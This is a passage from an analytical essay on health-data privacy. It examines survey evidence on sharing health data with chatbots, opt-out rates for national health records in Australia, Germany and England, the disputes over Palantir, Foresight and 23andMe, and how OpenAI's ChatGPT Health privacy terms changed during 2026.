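| Total | 13% | 87% | 100% |

About 11% of the people who were concerned had uploaded something, compared with about 20% of everyone else. The sample contained fewer than 200 uploaders, so the true difference could be much smaller, but these figures don't suggest that people's worries were unrelated to their behaviour.

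That leaves 8.5% of adults who were concerned and uploaded anyway. Most of them were only somewhat concerned. A quarter of uploaders, or about 3% of all adults, were very concerned. Someone can consistently be a little worried about a company's use of her biopsy report and still upload it because she badly wants to understand it. Some of the concerned uploaders may have removed their names first, or started to worry only afterwards.

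Privacy may not fully explain the link between concern and uploading, because people who dislike AI have other reasons to avoid it. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as explaining symptoms or lab results. The share was 60% among people more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, and 21% among those more concerned than excited.

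Pew also asked these users how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with a chatbot. 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. By contrast, most of the older Americans AARP surveyed were uncomfortable. But Pew asked only people who already used chatbots for health, and they are younger than average. Their use of a chatbot also doesn't mean they would share everything with it, since a quarter of them were uncomfortable sharing personal information at all.

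Some people who ask a chatbot about their health would otherwise get no advice. Among those who had used AI for health, 19% told KFF that a major reason was being unable to afford to see a doctor or other provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Young and low-income users cited these reasons more often. Lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30, compared with 6% of those aged 50 or over. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000.

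Such patients may be choosing health over privacy, as Harari predicted, but the price of a doctor's appointment is part of the reason. If an affordable clinic offered the same advice, some would presumably share their test results only with the clinic. We don't know how many, because KFF published these reasons for everyone who used AI for health, not separately for those who uploaded data.

Hardship can't be the main explanation, though. About four in five users did not give cost as a major reason, while 65% said they wanted quick information or support. According to Kikuchi and colleagues, 48% of upper-income Americans use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of those on lower incomes. But lower-income users are more likely to need them as a substitute for a doctor.

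Some people use chatbots for health questions partly to keep those questions private from doctors and family. In the KFF survey, 36% of users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. Pew found that 18% of all adults used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about.

More people are making this exchange. By June, 29% of adults were using AI for health information at least once a month, up from about 17% two years earlier, according to a second KFF (2026) poll. Chatbots have become more useful in that time, so people may be accepting the exchange because it offers them more, even if they care about privacy as much as they did in 2024.

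### When doing nothing counts as yes

People choose to upload a lab report, but many health systems include patients who have taken no action, and the number included depends heavily on the starting point. Svirsky describes an experiment by Acquisti and colleagues in which some people received an anonymous $10 gift card and could exchange it for a $12 card that was not anonymous. About half kept the anonymous card. Others received the $12 card first, and only 10% exchanged it for the anonymous $10 card, although both groups faced the same choice between $2 and privacy.

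Australia's national health record, now called My Health Record, began in 2012 as an opt-in system. By mid-2018 about 6 million people, roughly a quarter of the population, had a record. The government then announced that it would create one for everyone who did not object by the end of January 2019. About 2.5 million people, or 10%, objected, and the other 90% got a record.

About a quarter of Australians were counted as opting in and about a tenth opted out, which leaves about 65% who did neither. These people counted as having no record under the old opt-in rule and as participants under the new opt-out rule. The quarter overstates active choice because it includes about a million people from two regions that tried the opt-out system in 2016. Only about 2% of people opted out in those trials. They had the same right to refuse as people did in 2018, but far more people had heard of it by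 then.

Germany made the same change more recently. From 2021, patients could ask for an electronic patient record, but only a few per cent did. In January 2025, the public health insurers began to create records for everyone who did not object. Around 5% objected, and about 70 million people were given a record.

Few of the others were using their record themselves. In mid-2025, the Techniker, one of the largest insurers, counted about 750,000 active users among its 11 million records, or 7%. The AOK insurers counted about 200,000 among nearly 26 million, or less than 1%. Many doctors had yet to put anything in the records, and use has probably grown since. Still, most people with a record had never opened the app that let them see what was in it and hide parts of it.

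Patients who don't opt out may approve of the record, not care, or not know it exists. Some mean to object but never get round to it, and others have resigned themselves to losing control. In England, the share of people who think they have opted out is several times the official rate, so some patients may do nothing because they believe they have already opted out. An opt-out rate of 5% is compatible with any mixture of these reasons.

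Low use of the app is just as ambiguous. A patient can benefit from a record she never looks at, for example if a hospital finds her drug allergy there in an emergency. Many people never read their paper files either, and nobody took that to mean they wanted the files destroyed.

When opting out is easy and every patient has received a clear letter about it, a low opt-out rate means that few people objected strongly enough to take a few minutes to do it. A health ministry may reasonably count that in its favour. But the patients who stayed in were responding only to the uses the letter described. If the custodian later gives the records to an AI company for a purpose the letter left out, we can't infer from their silence whether they would accept it.

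## What public backlashes change

People sometimes discover that their health data has been used in a way nobody told them about. If their willingness to share is conditional, we would expect some of them to stop sharing. How institutions respond also bears on Harari's premise that rules will fail. England has had several disputes over such uses since 2014, involving family doctors' records, an American contractor and an AI model. Customers of a genetic testing company and users of Singapore's contact-tracing app have been similarly surprised.

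### Two plans to collect GP records

In January 2014, NHS England sent households a leaflet about care.data, its plan to copy coded records from family doctors (GPs) into a national database for research and planning. Many people said they never saw the leaflet, and doctors complained that their patients didn't know about the plan. NHS England postponed the scheme that February and closed it in 2016 without collecting any GP records.

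By May 2016, about 1.46 million people (2.6% of patients) had told their GP not to let their records leave the practice for purposes other than their own care, according to *Opt out rates over time*, a briefing by medConfidential, which campaigns for medical confidentiality. About 1.23 million had also told the national data body not to pass on what it held about them. For roughly two years, that body failed to act on some 700,000 of these objections and went on sharing the patients' hospital data.

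The government tried again on 12 May 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research. It would again have collected coded GP records from across England, with names and other identifiers replaced by codes. Patients had until 23 June to object, and campaigners urged them to do so. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June, which raised the share of registered patients who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%. Among people in their forties, the share more than doubled, to 6.04%. The government moved the start from July to September, then dropped the date and promised that anyone who opted out later could have their data deleted.

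Many of those 1.3 million people had probably filled in the wrong form. The national opt-out stops the NHS from using a patient's confidential data for most research and planning. A separate opt-out, which patients register with their GP, keeps the record from leaving the practice, so it mattered more for a plan to collect GP records. medConfidential points out that the rate of GP opt-outs rose by only about a quarter, to 3.3%, and blames NHS England for publicising only the national opt-out.

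The national rate has not fallen back since the government shelved the plan. The figures below for 2016 and 2025 come from medConfidential, and those for 2021 come from Tazare and colleagues. The last figure is the official rate that Understanding Patient Data published with its tracker.

| Date | National opt-out rate | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 2.2% | NHS England was about to close care.data |
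| End of May 2021 | 2.77% | The new GP plan was under three weeks old |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% | The first deadline had just passed |
| 1 November 2021 | 5.39% | The government had dropped the start date |
| March 2025 | about 5.6% | No national collection of this kind had begun |
| End of May 2026 | 5.62% | The dispute over Palantir was under way |

People may stay opted out through inertia, just as others stay in, so lasting opt-outs don't prove that lost trust never returns. An opt-out lasts until the patient cancels it, and someone who objected in a hurry in 2021 may not have thought about it since. The one clear attempt to win people back, however, had little success. In 2018, officials wrote to patients who had opted out and, by medConfidential's account, asked them to opt back in, but the total number of opt-outs kept rising over the following months.

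### The dispute over Palantir

The Federated Data Platform is software that lets NHS organisations see data from their separate systems in one place, for example to match patients on a waiting list with free operating theatres. In a briefing for MPs, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, Powell (2026) explains that each hospital trust controls its own version and NHS England runs a national one. In November 2023, NHS England gave the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group led by Palantir, an American data company. Campaigners object to Palantir's role in the NHS and to its work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement.

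In May 2026, the trade publication Digital Health reported that the NHS was giving staff from Palantir and other companies "unlimited access" to identifiable patient data. Louis Mosley of Palantir replied that the phrase referred to a technical permission in one part of the platform, not general access to NHS patient data. But NHS England had stated in its own privacy assessment that only NHS staff could see identifiable data in that part of the platform. On 3 June, the National Data Guardian (2026), which independently advises the health service on using patient data, said it had reviewed that assessment and had not known about the contractors.

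NHS England admitted the error and apologised the same month. According to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, three Palantir engineers had administrative access to this part of the platform, and another 33 engineers from various suppliers had access limited to particular projects. This part held only a few datasets, such as cancer waiting times, and the engineers did not routinely look at patient data. Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reports that Preet Kaur Gill, then the responsible minister, told MPs she was "very sorry", but that the correction "didn't change who has access to the data".

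Gill was right that the access itself had not changed, but that would do little to reassure someone who had consented, or didn't object, because of the earlier description. The National Data Guardian said in July that it could not verify whether the contractors' access was technically necessary. It also warned that people quickly lose confidence when they learn something unexpected about who can see their data.

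Gill's successor, James Frith, told the Health and Social Care Committee in a letter on 21 August that about 60,000 people had opted out over the previous four months, compared with a spike of about 20,000 when NHS England announced the platform in 2023 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). Frith attributed the rise to media interest, not to anything the programme had done, but he was concerned that mistrust of Palantir would make people less willing to share data with the NHS.

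Sixty thousand is about 0.1% of patients. In June 2021, more than 20 times as many people opted out in a quarter of the time. Frith's letter made the same comparison but put the opt-out rate before the 2021 plan at below 1%. That must be wrong, because Tazare and colleagues count 1.68 million opt-outs in the official data from the end of May 2021.

Opting out did not keep patients' data off the platform. Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister, had told Parliament in April that the national opt-out did not currently apply to it (Ahmed 2026, *NHS*). The National Data Guardian explained in its June statement that the opt-out covers secondary uses such as research, whereas the NHS was using the platform only to support care. It removed this explanation in July because the wording might have caused confusion. A patient who opted out to keep Palantir away from her record therefore failed to do so,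 but did withdraw the record from medical research, which she may have been happy to support.

Some people objected more directly. By the end of September, more than 44,000 had used their right under data protection law to demand that the platform stop handling their data, according to *44,000 object to Palantir's NHS data platform, the Guardian reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). An organisation that receives such an objection must stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. NHS England said it would respond as the law requires. The health charity Medact counted more than 85,000 formal complaints to hospitals. These figures can't be added together, because the same people may have opted out, objected and complained.

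On 16 November, Frith told MPs that Palantir's contract would end in March 2029. The contract began in March 2024 and committed NHS England to only three years. According to the *Contract explainer*, NHS England could then extend it by two years, and afterwards by one year twice, until March 2031. The government has therefore taken the two-year extension and given up the two one-year extensions. It will start looking for the next supplier in the second half of 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

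Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) treats the announcement that Palantir's contract will end in 2029 as a victory for the campaign. Palantir also welcomed it, calling it "good news for patients and for the NHS". Hegarty's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026), written for the campaign group Foxglove, is more accurate in saying that ministers could have told Palantir it was leaving in 2027 but chose to keep it for two more years.

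It is also unclear how much patients influenced the decision. Two parliamentary committees had urged ministers to use the break in 2027. The Health and Social Care Committee cited public confidence, as Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* reports. But the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) is mostly about the danger of depending on a few American suppliers, and Frith also spoke of "over-dependence" in November. That concern could have led the government to the same decision even if it had no worries about privacy.

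The benefits were in dispute too. The Health Foundation, a charity, found that one of the platform's tools brought "no noticeable improvement" in hospital discharges. *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to* (Koopman, 2026) describes an unpublished NHS England analysis, which found that delays for long-stay patients fell by 14.1% to 14.9% at trusts with the tool and rose by 2.9% to 3.5% at the others. That comparison can't show that the tool caused the difference, because trusts that adopt new software early may also be better run.

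Very little changes for patients' data. NHS England corrected its documents and said it was reviewing contractors' access, but the records stay on the platform. Palantir's software will handle them until 2029, and the government has promised a new tender for the period after that, which Palantir could win again. The government has not promised patients a way to refuse.

### An AI model that GP leaders stopped

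Foresight is an AI model that learns from patients' medical histories to predict what will happen to them next. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a version on records covering about 57 million people in England, with names and other direct identifiers removed. When they publicised it in May 2025, GP leaders on a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted them. They also questioned whether the project was a permitted use of the GP records, which the NHS had collected in 2020 for research on COVID-19. NHS England had approved the project as COVID-19 research but paused it after these objections.

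There was no wave of opt-outs before the pause, and one would not have helped much. According to medConfidential, the pandemic collection respected the opt-out that patients register with their GP, but not the national one. People who used only the national opt-out in June 2021 had therefore done nothing to keep their GP records out of Foresight, though most of them presumably thought they had.

The case complicates both sides of the argument about trust. Kuo and colleagues' focus groups might well have approved of the project, because predicting illness is a medical purpose, NHS England kept the model inside its own secure computing system, and academics rather than a technology company ran the work. But the NHS had collected the data for an emergency, and Harari's warning about temporary measures that outlast emergencies fits fairly well. A pause also stops people from using or developing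 the model without undoing its training on the records.

### 23andMe and TraceTogether

Customers of 23andMe could delete their data themselves, which English patients could not do with their GP records. The company sold saliva-based DNA tests and held genetic data on more than 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It planned to auction its assets, including the data. According to Bloomberg Government's *DNA Data of 15 Million People Up for Sale After 23andMe Demise* (2025), bidders had to comply with the company's privacy practices, but those practices did not restrict the transfer of customers' data in a sale. The attorneys general of California and Connecticut published instructions for deleting the data. Customers were already uneasy because a breach in 2023 had exposed data about some seven million of them.

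In June, the interim chief executive, Joseph Selsavage, told the House Oversight Committee that 1.9 million customers, about 15%, had asked the company to delete their data. The share is closer to 13% if the company had 15 million customers. The 15% figure is around six times the share of English patients who opted out in June 2021.

These customers had once been unusually willing to share, since they had paid to send a company their saliva, so they can't have cared more about privacy from the start. But deletion took a few clicks in their account, and officials told them how to do it. Most had long since received the results they paid for, so deleting their data meant giving up little except future updates. The unknown buyer also mattered, because customers couldn't judge a recipient without knowing who it was. The case therefore supports the view that more people refuse when refusing is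 easy and doesn't reduce their care, although about 85% still did nothing. Some had probably forgotten their account, and others may have wanted researchers to keep their data.

The backlash may also have influenced the terms of the sale. A court approved a $305 million bid from a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder. The non-profit outbid the drug company Regeneron and promised to honour the existing privacy policies and deletion requests. It received the data of everyone who had not asked for deletion. Anya Prince, a legal scholar at the University of Iowa, said in Science News' *What 23andMe's bankruptcy means for your genetic data* that the policy could change at any time, and that deletion was the one power customers had. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study, doubted even that power, because customers could not check whether research partners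 had deleted their copies.

Singapore's government broke a more explicit promise. It had said that data from TraceTogether, its contact-tracing app and token, would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already used it in a murder case. After an outcry, Parliament passed a law the next month that formally allowed police access, but only for seven categories of serious crime.

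People did not leave TraceTogether in large numbers. Participation later passed 90%, but that is weak evidence of trust, because residents soon needed TraceTogether to enter shops and workplaces. When the government wound down the programme in 2023, it deleted the data, except for what the police had obtained for the murder case.

### Whether a small opt-out damages research

When people withdraw from a national dataset, researchers lose some precision and may also draw the wrong conclusions. Tazare and colleagues estimate that a study of 10 million adults would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of the adults opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did. At today's opt-out rate, the loss of precision is slight.

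But people don't opt out at random. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of whether anxiety is linked to a cancer when in truth there is no link at all. If both conditions affect who opts out, the remaining records can show one anyway. Epidemiologists measure such links with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of cancer in people with and without anxiety and equals 1 when there is no link. Write s for the share of each group that stays in the data. The odds ratio that researchers then see is

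odds ratio = (s_both × s_neither) / (s_anxiety only × s_cancer only)

In an invented example where anxiety and cancer are unrelated, 5% of people with neither condition opt out, along with 10% of those with only one and 20% of those with both. The odds ratio among the people who remain is (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.90), or about 0.94, so anxiety would seem to protect people slightly from cancer. In a simulation of 10 million people, the margin of error on the odds ratio was only about 2%, so researchers could easily mistake this for a real effect. If 15% of those with both conditions opt out instead of 20%, the ratio is 0.997 and the bias almost disappears.

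Opt-outs distort simple counts more than they distort links between illnesses. If 1% of people have a stigmatised condition, and 20% of them opt out compared with 5% of everyone else, the data will show a rate of 0.84%. A health service that planned clinics from those figures would overlook nearly a sixth of the patients. Opt-outs can also distort comparisons between places, because opt-out rates vary widely. At the end of June 2021, the rate was 11.35% in Oldham and 2.31% in Doncaster.

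medConfidential thinks all this is exaggerated. It argues that the damage is always hypothetical, and that projects which go looking for evidence of it rarely publish that they found none. The managers of England's cancer registry insisted that the national opt-out would be a catastrophe for their data, and it wasn't. Large research organisations also want wider access to the pandemic collection because it is so valuable, even though it leaves out everyone who opted out with their GP. If opt-outs ruined datasets, medConfidential says, nobody would want this one.

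That last argument is a good one against the claim that opt-outs make data worthless, but few researchers need to claim that much. A dataset can be extremely valuable and still lead researchers to a wrong answer about heroin users. The absence of published harm is also weak evidence, because researchers can't see the records that would reveal the bias. The available evidence is partly reassuring, since Tazare and colleagues found no clear relationship between opt-outs and how deprived an area is, and medConfidential reads the official data the same way. NHS England could settle much of the dispute, without identifying anybody, by publishing counts of common and rare diagnoses with and without the patients who have opted out.

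At about 5%, opt-outs probably do little harm to most research and some harm to work on rare, stigmatised or local problems. They would do more harm at 20%, which is roughly the share of people who tell pollsters they have already opted out, according to medConfidential. Research organisations want a public awareness campaign, but medConfidential can't see why they expect it to lower the opt-out rate. If the campaign is honest, some people who wrongly believe they have opted out will discover the mistake and opt out.

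### Reading the small numbers

One can take these figures as proof that most people don't much mind. After months of hostile coverage of Palantir, about one patient in a thousand opted out. In April 2026, the UK Parliament petition *Introduce an NHS data opt-out & require a consultation for system expansions* had 2,261 signatures. It asked for an opt-out from the platform, which patients lack. Even in 2021, with a deadline and a national campaign, 95% of patients had not opted out by the end of June.

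That reasoning is partly right. Most people evidently did not feel strongly enough about Palantir to fill in a form, and campaigners who speak of a public revolt should admit it. But the 0.1% is a poor measure of concern. A well-informed opponent of the platform had no reason to use an opt-out that didn't apply to it. The patients most worried about their records had often already opted out in 2014 or 2021, so they could not do so again, and others wrongly thought they had opted out. The petition figure dates from before the news about contractors' access. medConfidential also cites surveys in which nearly half of people say they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the current rules, up from about 40% in 2014. The Hungarian and Dutch studies suggest that far fewer would actually do it, but the share of people who are concerned is surely well above 0.1%.

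The opposite reading is that a small number of objectors can change policy if doctors and campaigners are on their side. Foresight is the clearest example, because a committee of GPs halted it and opt-outs played no part. Doctors were also prominent opponents of both plans to collect GP records. They had practical power as well as moral authority, because each GP practice in England is legally responsible for its patients' records, and a scheme that needs those records is hard to run if practices refuse to cooperate.

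Doctors had less leverage over Palantir. Hospital trusts and NHS England control the data on the platform, so a doctor who objects can't withhold it. Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) calls the extension a "missed opportunity" and joins other groups in urging trusts to stop using the platform. Patients who complained had even less influence. The Christie, a cancer hospital in Manchester, received so many letters that it stopped answering them individually. Its *Statement on the Federated Data Platform* says only that the hospital told NHS England about the "strength of feeling". This difference in leverage may explain why two GP schemes collapsed while Palantir got an extension, but with so few cases that is only a plausible guess.

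Timing may matter just as much. The opponents of care.data and of the 2021 plan won before any GP records had been transferred, when the government could stop with little consequence beyond embarrassment. By 2026, hospitals were using Palantir's software every day and would have needed a replacement within months if they had stopped. 23andMe's customers could delete data the company already held, but only because it had given them a way to do so. Harari is right that pushback can restrain a custodian, but these cases suggest that it works best before the data is transferred. This is a particular problem with AI models, because the public may learn of one only after it has been trained, as happened with Foresight.

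## How health data reaches AI systems

AI companies can hold a lot of someone's health data without training a model on it, and they can train models on the records of patients who have never used a chatbot. People decide what to type into a chat and whether to connect a medical record or a watch. But they rarely know when an app passes their data to an advertiser, and hospitals seldom ask them before sharing records with a company that builds models.

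More people probably share health data with AI systems by typing it into a conversation than in any other way. OpenAI counted 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health in January 2026 and more than 300 million in July. Connected health records are newer, and OpenAI changed its rules for them three times in 2026.

### ChatGPT Health in 2026

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in the chatbot where people could connect medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) promised that health information and memories would "never flow back" into a user's other chats. ChatGPT could still use information from those chats to answer health questions, for example by taking account of a recent house move. OpenAI also promised not to train its foundation models on Health conversations. Its help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, from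 the waitlist period, said OpenAI would not use Health conversations for ads or show ads in Health.

Patients' records reach ChatGPT through b.well, a company that combines health data from many sources, after the patients sign in to their provider's portal. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, notes that Google had announced its own partnership with b.well three months earlier. One intermediary may therefore serve several AI companies, though that wouldn't mean they could see each other's data.

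In July, OpenAI opened the feature to adults across the United States and let ChatGPT use connected data in any conversation, not only in the dedicated health space. By default, ChatGPT asked before using the data. OpenAI reported that more than 70% of testers' health-related conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space. For example, someone looking for a recipe might want ChatGPT to remember a food allergy without thinking of this as a health question.

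A member of OpenAI's health team told reporters that the separate space "really wasn't working", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The same person described the 70% as a share of users, which is a much weaker claim than 70% of conversations. If every tester had nine health conversations inside the space and one outside it, 100% of users would have gone outside it, but for only 10% of their conversations.

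On 14 September, OpenAI changed the default for new connections so that ChatGPT could use connected data whenever it was relevant, without asking each time. ChatGPT would still ask if the user requested something sensitive, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data. OpenAI justified the change in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) by reporting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time.

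On 19 November, OpenAI extended Health to Android phones, the desktop app and dots, its agents that keep working between conversations. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI updated its privacy notice at the same time. The new notice allows OpenAI to improve its models with conversations that refer to connected records.

| From | Where ChatGPT can use connected data | Whether it asks first, by default | Whether OpenAI may train on conversations that use the data |
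|---|---|---|---|
| January | Only in the Health space | No | No |
| July | In any conversation | Yes | No |
| September | In any conversation | Only for sensitive actions (new connections) | No |
| November | In any conversation, and with dots | Only for sensitive actions | Yes, depending on the user's settings |

The November notice also weakened OpenAI's promise about ads. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't target ads using either the connected data or conversations based on it. The new notice rules this out only for the synced data and doesn't mention the conversations. This doesn't show that OpenAI uses the conversations for ads, but users no longer have an explicit promise that it won't. The change matters more than it would have a year ago because ChatGPT began showing ads to some Americans in February, though OpenAI said then that it would keep them away from health topics.

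### What the promises never covered

Even the January promise covered only part of what people told ChatGPT about their health. Someone who pasted a lab report into an ordinary chat, as Mollie Kerr did, was subject to OpenAI's usual rule, which allows training on chats unless the user opts out. If the testers' figure is right, most of their health conversations fell under that rule. Health still isn't available outside the United States, so all health conversations in other countries fall under it too.

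ChatGPT's memory can also retain details from a connected medical record. OpenAI says it doesn't create memories directly from the synced record, but it can create them from conversations that draw on the record. Suppose a woman connects a record that lists kidney disease and asks ChatGPT to plan a week of meals. ChatGPT might save a memory that she needs to limit salt because of her kidneys, and may use it months later in a chat about something else. Both the conversation and the memory remain if she disconnects her record.

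She can avoid this by turning memory off or using a temporary chat. OpenAI also suggests creating a project with its own memory for health conversations. This restores some of the separation that every user had in January, but people now have to know they want it and set it up themselves.

Other privacy features protect people from someone who picks up their phone, but not from the company. In October, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which disappear from the normal history and open only with a PIN or the device's authentication. Locking a chat doesn't change whether OpenAI may train on it. The lock may still be the protection a teenager needs most if she is hiding a pregnancy from her parents.

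The privacy notice also lets OpenAI disclose personal data to its service providers, to comply with the law, or as part of a business transaction. OpenAI says that it doesn't sell users' personal data, but the data could still pass to a new owner if the company were sold. 23andMe's customers faced this possibility when that company went bankrupt.

Users can connect a growing range of other information alongside their health data. In September and October, OpenAI let Americans on some plans connect their credit reports, extended its bank-account feature to free users, and let people connect iCloud mail and calendars. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that users can combine connected health data with other apps in one conversation, with extra safeguards for sensitive actions. Harari's second premise was that data would accumulate with an organisation able to exploit it. Here it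 can accumulate with one company because users voluntarily connect one useful service after another.

### Convenience or erosion

OpenAI presents the changes as a response to what users found useful, and some evidence supports this. In January, it had planned for ChatGPT to suggest moving to the Health space whenever someone raised a health question in an ordinary chat, but testers still had most of these conversations outside that space. A privacy protection does little if most people don't use it. When OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected data in all chats in July, it also extended its promise not to train on conversations that used the data to the ordinary chats where most health conversations took place.

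The medical benefit can be large. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that while she was in hospital with an infection, a junior doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. She checked it against her medical history in ChatGPT, which warned that the drug could reactivate a serious infection from years before. But ChatGPT could have given the same warning in a separate health space. Only everyday questions, such as where to eat with a food allergy, require health data to be available everywhere.

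Critics can point out that OpenAI loosened the protections in steps. In January, ChatGPT didn't need to ask before using the data, because the data couldn't leave the Health space. In July, OpenAI replaced that barrier with a request for permission, and in September it removed most of the requests by default. Each change looks modest compared with the one before, but someone who connects a record today gets neither of the original protections unless she changes the settings.

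The day after the January launch, Sara Geoghegan, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, unrelated to the medical records company Epic), warned that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms "at any time" (*ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). OpenAI dropped one of the central promises within eleven months.

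The July figure can also be interpreted differently. Testers who asked health questions in ordinary chats may have found the separate space inconvenient, or they may have been content to leave their records there. OpenAI could have found out which by offering both designs to similar groups and letting people switch.

The September figure is better evidence, because people had to choose to turn off the requests, and people usually keep the default. But the request let them allow access once or always, and many people choose "always" just to stop being asked. Up to 30% of users had not chosen it, and new users who share their preference now have to find the setting.

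Neither figure supports the November change. Users don't get better answers in a conversation because OpenAI may later train on it. OpenAI's stated reason is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant", which would help later users, and some people would gladly contribute to that. OpenAI could have asked them to opt in, but the change applies to anyone who left the ordinary training setting on, perhaps because they had read in July that it didn't affect conversations using their records. The notice says only that OpenAI "may" tell users separately about important changes. So the July and September changes reduced privacy but look like responses to real behaviour, while the November change looks more like erosion.

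### How other companies compare

OpenAI's rivals have similar rules for training on ordinary conversations. Google and Microsoft train on consumers' chats unless the consumer opts out. Google also has people review some Gemini chats, and keeps those for up to three years. Anthropic generally didn't train on consumers' chats until autumn 2025, when it asked users to decide, with the switch already set to allow training. If they accept, it keeps their chats for up to five years. Meta trains on conversations with its assistant and has offered Americans no general way to opt out.

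The companies differ more on advertising. Meta uses conversations with its AI to target ads. It announced this in October 2025 and began that December, with no opt-out, but initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics or several other sensitive subjects to target ads.

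That exclusion works only as well as Meta's method of deciding what counts as health. A question about the symptoms of coeliac disease clearly does, but a request for a week of gluten-free dinners could be classed as cooking. An advertiser who reached everyone interested in gluten-free food would reach many people with the disease without using a medical category.

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026 and promised to keep ads out of Claude, its chatbot. Microsoft already shows ads in Copilot, its assistant. Google said in 2025 that it wasn't using Gemini conversations to show ads and would tell users if that changed. When it bought Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, it made a firmer commitment to the European Commission not to use Europeans' Fitbit health data for its search and other ads for at least ten years.

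Several companies started out handling medical records much as OpenAI did. Anthropic let paying American users connect their records to Claude in January 2026 and said it would not train on their health data. In March, Microsoft announced Copilot Health, which keeps health data separate from the rest of Copilot and excludes it from training. OpenAI abandoned separation four months later, but its claim that separation doesn't work will look weaker if Microsoft's users turn out to be happy with the design.

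Amazon owns a healthcare provider, the American clinic chain One Medical, which gave its patients an AI assistant that can draw on their records in January 2026. When Amazon bought the chain, it promised not to use patients' health information to market its other products without their clear permission. Unlike OpenAI, a clinic also has legal duties to patients as the custodian of their records, so One Medical's patients don't depend on Amazon's promise alone.

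Patients can't fully check these promises. They can see whether a chatbot shows them an ad, but not which conversations a company used to train a model.

### Apps that passed health data to advertisers

Promises of this kind have failed before. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, brought a case against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. GoodRx had promised not to give advertisers information about people's health conditions, but according to the FTC, it shared such data with Facebook, Google and others. It said that in 2019 GoodRx uploaded to Facebook the contact details of users who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure, so that it could show them health ads. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising.

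A month later, the FTC brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service. BetterHelp had told people who filled in its intake questionnaire that their answers would stay private. But it uploaded the email addresses of millions of visitors and clients to Facebook, which matched more than 4 million of them to accounts. Everyone on the list had shown an interest in therapy, though the addresses didn't reveal a diagnosis.

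BetterHelp had "hashed" the addresses, turning each one into a fixed string of characters that can't easily be turned back. This hides the addresses from a thief, but Facebook can identify its own users by hashing their addresses in the same way and looking for identical strings. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, roughly $10 for each customer eligible for a refund.

In the case of Flo, a period-tracking app, the company that received the data, Facebook, also lost in court. Like many apps, Flo contained free software from Facebook that told the company what users did in the app as they did it. Developers could define their own events to report, and some of Flo's revealed whether a woman was pregnant or trying to conceive. Flo had promised to keep such information private. It settled with the FTC in 2021, and Flo and Google later agreed to settle a class action by users.

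Meta, Facebook's owner, went to trial in that case, and in August 2025 the jury found that the company had violated California's privacy law by recording users' communications without their consent. Meta disputed the verdict and said its terms forbid developers from sending it health information. The law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so full damages for a million women would total $5 billion, far more than the FTC obtained from GoodRx and BetterHelp together.

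These users hadn't agreed to trade their privacy for health on these terms. They gave their data to a service that helped them, and the service gave it to an advertising company. Advertising systems are AI systems too, because they learn from such data whom to show an ad. The services stopped sharing the data only after journalists or regulators found out, which in Flo's case took more than two years.

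Chatbots could pass data on in a similar way. In January, OpenAI explained on its help page that a third-party app the user had enabled in Health might receive relevant parts of the conversation, along with the user's approximate location and device type. OpenAI kept such apps off by default and reviewed their security. Even so, a user who asks ChatGPT to turn a diabetic meal plan into a grocery order has to trust the grocery company as well as OpenAI.

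### Hospitals that share records

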